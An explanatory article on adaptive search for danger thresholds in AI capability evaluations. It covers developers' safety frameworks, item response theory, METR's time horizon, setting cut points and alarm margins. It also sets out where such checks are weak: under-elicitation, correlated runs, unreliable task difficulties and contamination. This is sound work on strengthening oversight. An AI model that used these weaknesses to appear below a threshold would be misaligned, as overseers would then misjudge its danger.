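# Adaptive search for danger thresholds in dangerous capability evaluations

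## The problem of finding a danger threshold with few tests

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. The results inform decisions about safeguards. Several leading developers have named capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. The main purpose of the evaluation is to find out whether the model has reached such a threshold.

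Good tests are expensive and new models arrive every few months, so evaluators cannot run every test. One response is adaptive testing, in which the evaluator chooses each task based on the results so far and runs few tasks whose outcome is nearly certain. School and professional exams have used this method for decades, but its use on AI models is recent. Most of the published work on AI models aims to produce scores and rankings from fewer tests, which is a different problem from locating a threshold.

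### Kinds of evaluation and what they cost

The simplest evaluations are question sets. The model answers hundreds or thousands of written questions, on topics such as virology or software flaws, and a program or another model marks the answers. Agent tasks require action as well as knowledge. The evaluator gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. One widely used collection of agent tasks, CyBench, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. Anthropic's model Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body.

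In a simulated network, or cyber range, the model has to complete many such steps to get through an imitation of an organisation's computers, and an early mistake can keep it from reaching the later ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds these ranges, and a version of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 has solved a complex one. The institute has studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In trials with human users, one group attempts a task with the model's help and a comparison group attempts it without. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift".

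The price of a single run, meaning one attempt by a model at one task under stated conditions, varies widely across these kinds. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer to a written question costs half a cent, while an agent that uses 100 million tokens attacking a simulated network costs $1,000. The evaluator has to pay for several runs, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In a human trial, the evaluator pays participants for hours or weeks of work, and pays experts to supervise and grade them.

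More realistic tests tend to cost more, but running only the cheap ones is not enough. A model can score well on virology questions and still be of little use to someone with a failed culture in the laboratory, which is where the harm that developers worry about happens.

### How developers use thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is still the newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). One threshold concerns existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. For such models, Anthropic commits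 to maintaining protections that include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls and security against theft.

Thresholds used to be tied more closely to consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

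Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, a model reaches the cyberattack level when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The definition is therefore about uplift. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to provide early warning in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment.

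OpenAI uses two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open routes without precedent, in the wording of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose newest published version dates from April 2025, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never means to release it. For cyberattack, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates:

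- without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them;
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it still applied these conditions in September, when it judged that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold.

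All three thresholds are written as sentences, and whether they are met depends largely on how words like "significantly" and "many" are read. Before a search can begin, someone has to choose a cut point, the place on a measured scale of difficulty that stands for the threshold. This is easier for some thresholds than for others. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to observe or *expect* a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. No set of tasks given to one model could show whether that condition is met. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic attributes the decision to what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it has observed from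 current models. A day earlier, the company had published a document on its newest model, in which it judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

Outsiders can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Adaptive search is most useful where tasks can serve as a proxy for the threshold, as they roughly can in cybersecurity.

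### The search problem

Suppose an evaluator has a set of tasks and a rough idea of how hard each one is. A model's chance of success falls as task difficulty, *d*, rises, and usually increases with elicitation effort, *e*. Elicitation effort is the resources the evaluator spends to get the model's best performance, such as tokens, repeated attempts and better tools. The model's ability at a given effort, written θ(*e*), is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

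The threshold supplies two more quantities. One is the cut point, *c*. The other is the effort that matters for the danger in question, *e*\*, which might be what a determined criminal group could muster. The evaluator then wants to know whether

θ(*e*\*) ≥ *c*,

and has to decide on the strength of a limited number of runs, whose total cost must stay within a budget. The answer is yes or no, though an honest evaluator also needs a way of reporting that the budget ran out first.

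Effort should have its own axis because *e*\* may be more effort than the evaluator can put in. Google's framework acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a capability than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. Evaluators also sometimes put in less effort than they could. Anthropic (2026) disclosed, in an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

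Because results depend on both task difficulty and the evaluator's effort, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model repeatedly solves tasks at the cut point with little effort from the evaluator, the answer is probably yes, since more effort is unlikely to make the model do worse. If it fails, the tasks may be too hard for it, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough, so a "no" usually takes more work to establish than a "yes".

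The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Missing a threshold can lead to the release of a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm costs money and time. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Statistics cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, so whoever sets the policy has to decide.

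Finding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is a different problem from estimating its score. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50, and a model's estimated ability is 20, with a margin of error of 15 points. That is enough to answer the threshold question, at least at that level of effort, because the top of the range is well below 50. A published score would need a much smaller margin, say 2 points. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so getting from 15 points to 2 takes about 56 times as many. For a model whose true ability is 48, a margin of 2 points is precise enough for a leaderboard but still leaves open whether the model is below the threshold.

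Ranking models is a different task from deciding whether they have passed a danger threshold. To rank two models with abilities of 80 and 85, an evaluator must tell them apart. Their order doesn't matter for the threshold decision, because both are far past the cut point and need the safeguards. Showing that a method can reproduce a leaderboard with a tenth of the tests therefore doesn't show that it can find thresholds with a tenth of the tests. The saving could be larger or smaller, depending mostly on how close the model is to the cut point.

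### Fixed batteries and adaptive tests

A fixed battery gives every model the same tasks. An adaptive test works like a teacher finding a child's reading level. The teacher has sixteen passages, ordered from easy to hard, and starts near the middle. The teacher picks a harder passage next if the child reads fluently and an easier one if the child stumbles. If children were perfectly consistent, four passages would be enough to find the level, because each one halves the remaining range. A fixed battery would use all sixteen, though most would be far too easy or far too hard to help find the child's level.

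The narrower threshold question is whether the child can cope with the fourth-grade textbook. To answer it, the teacher should go more or less straight to fourth-grade passages. One passage would be enough if the child were perfectly consistent, but real children have good and bad moments, so the teacher hears a few more, stopping early if the results are lopsided and continuing if they are mixed. Much of the reduction in testing in a threshold search comes from knowing when to stop. The effort axis also has a classroom equivalent. A child who reads badly may have left their glasses at home, in which case it is more useful to find the glasses than to try an easier passage.

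Fixed batteries have advantages over adaptive tests. Anyone can compare two models on them without using a statistical model, the evaluator can launch all the runs at once, and nobody needs to know the difficulty of each task in advance. An adaptive test draws on an item bank, a stock of tasks with known difficulties. If those difficulties are wrong, the test will select the wrong tasks while still appearing reliable.

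Frontier evaluations today are somewhat adaptive between rounds of testing. Google may use lightweight versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that an updated model remains below a critical level, and it studies a model more closely if it reaches an alert threshold. Google may also test more often if progress speeds up. OpenAI's handling of Astra was similar. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI concluded from early results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. More testing followed. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model builds exploits for known flaws, but the testers worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training. They built a new set from 20 high-severity flaws disclosed more recently, and experts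 directed the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

Each step in that sequence depended on the results of the one before, so it was loosely an adaptive search, but people chose the steps, and they chose whole test sets rather than single tasks. Neither Google's framework nor OpenAI's two accounts of Astra contains a rule for using the results so far to pick the next task, or a stopping rule with a stated chance of error. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies on reasoned argument instead. The developers' published procedures are therefore hardly adaptive in the stricter sense of the reading test.

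Leaving the choice of tasks to people has some merit. Astra would have succeeded repeatedly on tasks an algorithm picked from ExploitBench, and the algorithm might have stopped early. Human testers built another benchmark because they doubted ExploitBench itself.

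## Placing models and tasks on one difficulty scale

To compare a model's ability with a cut point, an evaluator needs both on the same scale as the tasks. Item response theory, a standard family of statistical models in psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities), places test takers and test items on a single scale based on which items each test taker got right. In AI evaluation, the test takers are AI models and the items are questions or agent tasks.

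### The response curve

The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability *P* that a model of ability θ succeeds in one run on a task of difficulty *d*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *d*)))

*P* depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. If the two are equal, exp(0) is 1 and *P* is one half, which fits the definition of ability as the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. A model one step above a task succeeds 73 percent of the time, and a model three steps above it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

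The Rasch model has one parameter per task, its difficulty. The two-parameter model adds the task's discrimination, *a*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

Discrimination, *a*, is how sharply success on a task separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. A one-step advantage over the task's difficulty raises the chance of success from 50 to 88 percent if *a* is 2, but only to 62 percent if *a* is 0.5. Discrimination may be low because luck plays a large part in the task or the grading is erratic. Some versions include a third parameter, a floor for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice questions but hardly at all for agent tasks.

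Plotting *P* against task difficulty for one model gives its response curve. The curve starts near 1 for easy tasks, passes through one half where the difficulty equals the model's ability, and falls towards 0 for hard tasks.

### How much one run is worth

Some runs narrow the uncertainty about ability much more than others. To see why, let *y* be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood measures how well a candidate value of θ explains that result:

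*y* log *P* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*)

As θ rises, *P* rises at the rate *aP*(1 − *P*). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to θ and simplifying therefore gives a slope of

*a*(*y* − *P*).

This is the result minus the prediction, multiplied by the discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a textbook chapter on fitting such models to AI results, explains for the Rasch case that a model's ability estimate should go up if it does better than predicted and down if it does worse. A success that was already nearly certain hardly changes the estimate.

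Fisher information is the average of the square of that slope. The average of (*y* − *P*)² is *P*(1 − *P*), the variance of a single yes-or-no result, so the information from one run is

*a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

Since *P*(1 − *P*) equals ¼ − (*P* − ½)², it is largest when *P* is one half. The most informative task is therefore one the model is equally likely to pass or fail. Information from independent runs adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

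Consider seven tasks that take a skilled person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. Each doubling counts as one step of difficulty, so the difficulties run from 0 to 6. Let *a* be 1 for every task, and put the cut point at 4, the level of the 16-hour task. For a model whose ability is exactly 4, the formulas give these values:

| Human time (hours) | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information from one run |
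|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 32 | 5 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 64 | 6 | 12% | 0.10 |

A fixed battery that runs each task once yields 0.92 units of information in total. Seven runs on the 16-hour task yield 1.75, so the fixed battery needs 1.9 times as many runs for the same precision. Estimating the model's level with a 95 percent margin of one step either way, or a factor of two in hours, takes about 15 runs on the 16-hour task or about 29 spread evenly over the battery. The two easiest tasks take two-sevenths of the battery's runs but supply less than 7 percent of its information.

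Those figures are for estimating a model's ability, and a different task can be best for deciding whether the model is below the threshold. For a model of ability 1, a run on the 16-hour task yields only 0.05 because the model almost always fails, and the 2-hour task would estimate its ability far better. But such a model will usually fail the 16-hour task in five runs out of five, which a model at the cut point would do only 3 percent of the time. Five failures are therefore good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

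### Finding the difficulties

The example takes the difficulties as given. In practice someone has to find them, a step that psychometricians call calibration.

One method starts with a table of which models succeeded on which tasks, then finds the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, did this with the Rasch model for 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. When they tested the fit on held-out answers, it gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One number per model and one per question therefore explain a good deal of the variation in results, at least on question sets. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also puts models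 on a single scale, by combining many benchmarks.

When analysts calibrate a scale from results, the data cannot fix its zero point, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. They often set the average ability to zero, which doesn't affect rankings. But the average rises when stronger models join the sample, so a cut point of 4 would then mark a different level of danger than it did on last year's scale. A threshold search therefore needs a stable reference point, such as a set of tasks with fixed difficulties.

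Estimating abilities and difficulties together also biases the difficulties when each model has attempted only a few items. Stanford AIMS Lab considers the bias small for benchmarks of more than 100 questions, but an evaluator may have far fewer agent tasks than that in any one area of danger. The worst case is a task that no model has solved. The results fit equally well whether the task is slightly too hard or nearly impossible, so its estimated difficulty has no upper limit. An analyst can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance what difficulties are plausible, but the estimate then depends mostly on that assumption. Until some model reaches a danger threshold, many of the tasks at that level will be unsolved.

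Human completion times avoid this problem, because people can solve tasks that no model can. The evaluator pays skilled people to do each task, times them, and treats longer tasks as harder. The scale doesn't shift when new models arrive, and policymakers can understand its unit. But collecting the times is expensive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

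It is cheaper to ask an expert to estimate how long a task would take, or how hard it is. METR (2026) checked such estimates against timed attempts on the same tasks and concluded that about 80 percent fall within a factor of four of the task's true length. A factor of four is two steps on the seven-task scale, so a task that an expert puts at 16 hours could plausibly have a difficulty from 2 to 6. A single timed attempt is only somewhat more accurate, at about a factor of three, but averaging several attempts reduces the error.

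An evaluator can also estimate a task's difficulty from its wording. In the method that Truong and colleagues developed at Stanford, a program learns from questions of known difficulty to predict the difficulty of new ones from their text, so the evaluator can add a question without first running it on dozens of models. The method is called "amortized" because the work of the original calibration is spread over all later questions. Wording is probably a weaker guide for agent tasks, because an instruction to break into a server may be one sentence long whether the flaw is obvious or deeply buried.

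### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known scale based on human time. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in March 2025 with 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. For most of the longer tasks they hired contractors with around five years' experience, offered bonuses for success and speed, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. To each model's results, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve:

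*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is the slope of the curve. This is the two-parameter formula with log *t* as the difficulty and log *h* as the ability. If times are in hours and logarithms are base 2, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an ability of 4 on the seven-task scale.

Ordinary item response theory estimates task difficulties from the test results, but this method sets them in advance from human timings, so the fit estimates only two numbers for each AI model. The slope is fitted per AI model, not per task, so the method treats all tasks of the same length as interchangeable. This is a drawback for adaptive testing, because the evaluator cannot tell a 16-hour task that discriminates sharply from one where the outcome is mostly noise. METR lists task-specific discrimination among the improvements it has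 yet to try.

The fitted curves are also flatter than the one in the seven-task example. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time was roughly a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, which implies a discrimination of about 0.6 per step instead of 1. The best possible run yields information of 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the evaluator needs nearly three times as many runs for the same precision. Choosing tasks well also saves a smaller share of the runs. With *a* at 0.6, the fixed battery needs only 1.4 times as many runs as the 16-hour task, down from 1.9, because even badly chosen tasks have uncertain outcomes on a flat curve.

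In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of those and estimated the rest. METR also moved from its own testing platform to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the changes in models' estimated horizons came from the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

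The estimated horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly, from 4.8 hours to 5.3, but the upper end of the 95 percent interval dropped from about 21 hours to about 12. A cut point at 16 hours would have fallen inside the old interval, so only the new results would have been precise enough to place the model below it.

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. By May it was warning that its task suite was unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, and a November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

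### Testing the assumptions

This arithmetic depends on assumptions that AI models only partly satisfy. The information total for seven runs on one task assumes that the runs are independent, and the failure of this assumption is the most damaging one for a threshold search. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. If runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were.

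METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 percent success rate at that length therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

This can reverse the result of the seven-task example. If two runs on the same task have correlation ρ, then *n* runs are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Treating GPT-5's mixed results as even chances gives a ρ of about two-thirds, so seven runs on one task are equivalent to 1.4 independent runs. The information from the 16-hour task then falls from 1.75 to 0.35, well below the 0.92 from the fixed battery, which uses seven different tasks. Concentrating on the cut point helps only if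 the evaluator has several different tasks of that difficulty. It is safest to read "the 16-hour task" in the example as a supply of equally hard tasks, with a fresh one for each run.

Better calibration of task difficulty would recover some of the loss. If other models' results show that a supposed 16-hour task is much harder than that, repeated failures on it are no longer misleading. Nguyen and Fithian gave every task its own difficulty for this reason. They still included a correlation between repeated runs, because one ability value per model and one difficulty value per task don't fully describe how a particular model will do on a particular task.

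Using a single scale also assumes that one ability determines performance on every task. In a reply to critics, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is five to seven steps, nearly the whole length of the seven-task scale. A model's ability can also vary within METR's software tasks. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of eight-hour research engineering tasks, a type on which that model was unusually strong. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Danger thresholds concern particular skills, and a model could be mediocre at software engineering but very good at writing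 exploits. A search for a cyberattack threshold therefore needs a scale built from cyberattack tasks.

The smooth S-shaped curve is another simplification, and it can produce strange results. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force a shallower slope. Since the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, the shallower slope pushed the halfway point towards longer tasks. METR tried eleven other curves and fitting methods, and the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for this model. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave every AI model the same slope. The shape of the curve matters less when an evaluator relies mainly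 on runs near the cut point, because careless mistakes on trivial tasks then have little influence on the estimate.

Finally, the difficulties have to hold for models that did not exist at the time of calibration. Past results do carry over to some extent. Kwa and colleagues found that, after allowing for task length, models' unexpected successes and failures still had an average correlation of 0.40, so a task that is harder than its length suggests for one model is often harder for others too. But new training can change the order of difficulty. Opus 4.5 failed every run on two of METR's public tasks, one on research engineering and one on local research, so its results could not show which was harder. Its successor, Opus 4.6, solved the engineering task in every run but never solved the other.

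### Is human time a good proxy for difficulty?

Critics doubt that human time, though easy to understand, measures what AI models find hard. Some of the evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues' own data. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a situation that changes while the model works. For tasks of a given length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Many real attacks are presumably messy too, so a model's horizon on tidy tasks may overstate what it can do against a real target.

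The measurement also depends on who is timed. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, a difference of two to four steps of difficulty for the same work. METR usually times people who are new to the material, so its time estimates are closer to a new contractor's than to an experienced insider's.

Doubling the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the flat stretch, the relationship was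 close to a straight line, but they warn that there is no reason to expect the line to continue for longer tasks. If it flattened around 16 hours, a cut point there would be nearly useless, because models with very similar abilities could have horizons of 8 and 32 hours.

METR concedes much of this. In its March 2026 note, it calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult tasks are for models. In the reply to critics, one of the original paper's main authors declined to say whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author also acknowledged that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether models could do it, but defended the paper on the grounds that it was meant to measure a trend. Across tasks that take from about a second to many hours, the logarithm of human time had a correlation of 0.91 with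 the average success rate. Over such a range, a twofold error in one model's horizon has little effect on the estimated growth rate.

Later work supports that defence. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities on a scale not measured in hours, and after rescaling, their estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. So METR's numbers seem to track a real ability, even where the conversion into hours is doubtful.

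A threshold search, however, needs a model's level relative to one point, and that level is much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is more than one step on the seven-task scale, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a cut point. A correlation across the whole range is also of little help if few tasks are near the threshold. Shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original suite had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing.

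An evaluator can depend less on human hours by tying the threshold to particular tasks. If experts agree that solving a certain kind of task would amount to a dangerous capability, the evaluator can test the model on tasks of that kind directly. The evaluator then needs the hours only to put the easier and harder tasks in a rough order, so an error in them wastes some runs but doesn't move the threshold.

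## Turning a risk threshold into a point on the scale

Turning a threshold written in words into a point on a scale of tasks takes several steps of reasoning, and each step needs a judgment that can't be made from test results. If the chosen cut point is wrong, even an efficient search will give a precise result that doesn't answer the intended question.

### From tolerable risk to a set of tasks

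Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision that the results will inform and working down to the tasks. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of a model that could help people attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried about software developers who work at the site but have no security training. They already know the target and how to program, so help with either adds little. They lack the skill to move between machines on a network without setting off alarms, so that is the capability to test. A model reaches the threshold if it can supply that skill and has a high probability of evading standard security software.

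This example uses invented numbers to show the full calculation. A government will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model's help leads to a disastrous cyberattack. Its analysts expect 200 criminal groups to attempt one attack each per year, and think 1 percent of successful attacks would turn into disasters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of disasters per year is 200 × *p* × 0.01, or 2*p*, so *p* can be at most 0.0005. Suppose an attack has five independent stages and the model gets one try at each. Its chance of success at each stage can then be at most the fifth root of 0.0005, or about 22 percent. Experts judge each stage to be as hard as the 64-hour task on the seven-task scale, which has a difficulty of 6. With a discrimination of 1, a model that succeeds on such tasks 22 percent of the time has an ability of about 4.7. The cut point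 is therefore about 4.7, which corresponds to a task of about 26 hours.

Some of these judgments matter much more than others. If there are 2,000 groups instead of 200, the cut point falls by only about half a step, and a tenfold stricter tolerance has the same effect. If each stage is as hard as a 32-hour task instead of a 64-hour one, the cut point falls by a full step. If attackers get three independent tries at each stage, it falls by 1.2 steps. For an attack with several stages, then, people who disagree tenfold about acceptable risk may still roughly agree on the cut point, while a modest disagreement about how attacks work can move it a long way. (For a single-stage attack, the tenfold disagreement would be worth 2.3 steps.)

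Developers rarely state the first number in the chain, which is how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining this tolerance, and many used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Anthropic and Google have since issued new versions, but both still state their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company with no explicit tolerance still has an implicit one, which follows from its choice of safeguards and is hard for outsiders to scrutinise. An explicit tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards.

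Gekker and colleagues nevertheless want decisions to rest mainly on capability thresholds, not on risk estimates. They say a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, it should correspond closely to the threat, and experts who see the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed it. An estimate that depends on the number of criminal groups would probably fail the last requirement.

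### How exams set pass marks

Exam boards have a similar problem. A nursing board wants to license people who are safe to practise, and has to translate that standard into a pass mark. In two common methods, a panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass.

In the Angoff method, each panellist estimates the borderline candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of those chances is the score the panellist would expect from that candidate, and the panel's average becomes the pass mark. A panellist who puts the chances on three questions at 90, 60 and 30 percent is proposing a pass mark of 1.8 out of 3. The pass mark is a score on a fixed set of questions, which is awkward for an adaptive test because candidates get different questions.

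The bookmark method gives a position on the ability scale directly. The exam board orders the questions from easiest to hardest. Each panellist works through them and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success drops below an agreed level, often two-thirds. The cut point is the ability at which a candidate has that chance of success on the last question before the bookmark.

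Suppose five security experts do this with the seven tasks. They imagine the weakest model that would make attacks by criminal groups intolerably likely to succeed. One expert places the bookmark just after the 8-hour task, three place it after the 16-hour task and one after the 32-hour task. The median is the 16-hour task, which has a difficulty of 4. A two-thirds chance means odds of 2 to 1, so

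exp(*c* − 4) = 2, which gives *c* = 4 + ln 2 ≈ 4.7.

That matches the cut point from the attack calculation only because both sets of numbers are invented. A real panel could easily differ from a real calculation by a step or two, and the reason would be worth finding out.

The two-thirds level is a convention, and changing it moves the cut point. With the same bookmark, a level of one-half gives a cut point of 4, or 16 hours, and a level of 80 percent gives 5.4, or about 42 hours. Panellists are supposed to cancel this difference by placing their bookmarks earlier when the required chance is higher, but it is hard to imagine a borderline candidate that precisely. The cut point also depends on the slope, or discrimination. If the discrimination is 0.6, as METR's results suggest, the two-thirds level gives a cut point of 5.2 instead of 4.7.

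No frontier evaluator appears to have published a cut point set by either method. Experts do take part in the decisions, as they did when OpenAI assessed Astra, but judging one model's results is different from marking a point on a scale in advance. Exam panels also have the advantage that their members have usually taught or supervised borderline candidates. Members of an AI panel could not have comparable experience until a borderline dangerous model exists.

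### Early warnings and safety margins

Because both the cut point and the model's ability are uncertain, an evaluator may want to act before the estimate reaches the cut point. Google does this with alert thresholds for its critical capability levels. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model with its existing, lighter safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a phrase that doesn't specify the distance. In the current policy, Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, which would trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards.

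A margin reduces missed crossings but causes more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator runs 16 different tasks near the model's level, each with a discrimination of 1, so that the standard error of the ability estimate is half a step. The evaluator raises the alarm if the estimate reaches a set alarm level. The table gives the chance of an alarm when the alarm level is at the cut point and when it is one step lower.

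| Model's true ability | Alarm level at the cut point | Alarm level one step lower |
|---|---|---|
| One step above the cut point | 98% | over 99% |
| At the cut point | 50% | 98% |
| Half a step below | 16% | 84% |
| One step below | 2% | 50% |
| Two steps below | under 1% | 2% |

Without a margin, the evaluator misses half of the models that have only just reached the threshold. With a one-step margin, the evaluator misses only 2 percent of them but also flags half of the models a full step below the threshold. More testing eases this tradeoff. With 64 runs, the standard error falls to a quarter of a step, so an evaluator using a half-step margin misses 2 percent of models at the threshold and flags only 2 percent of those a full step below it.

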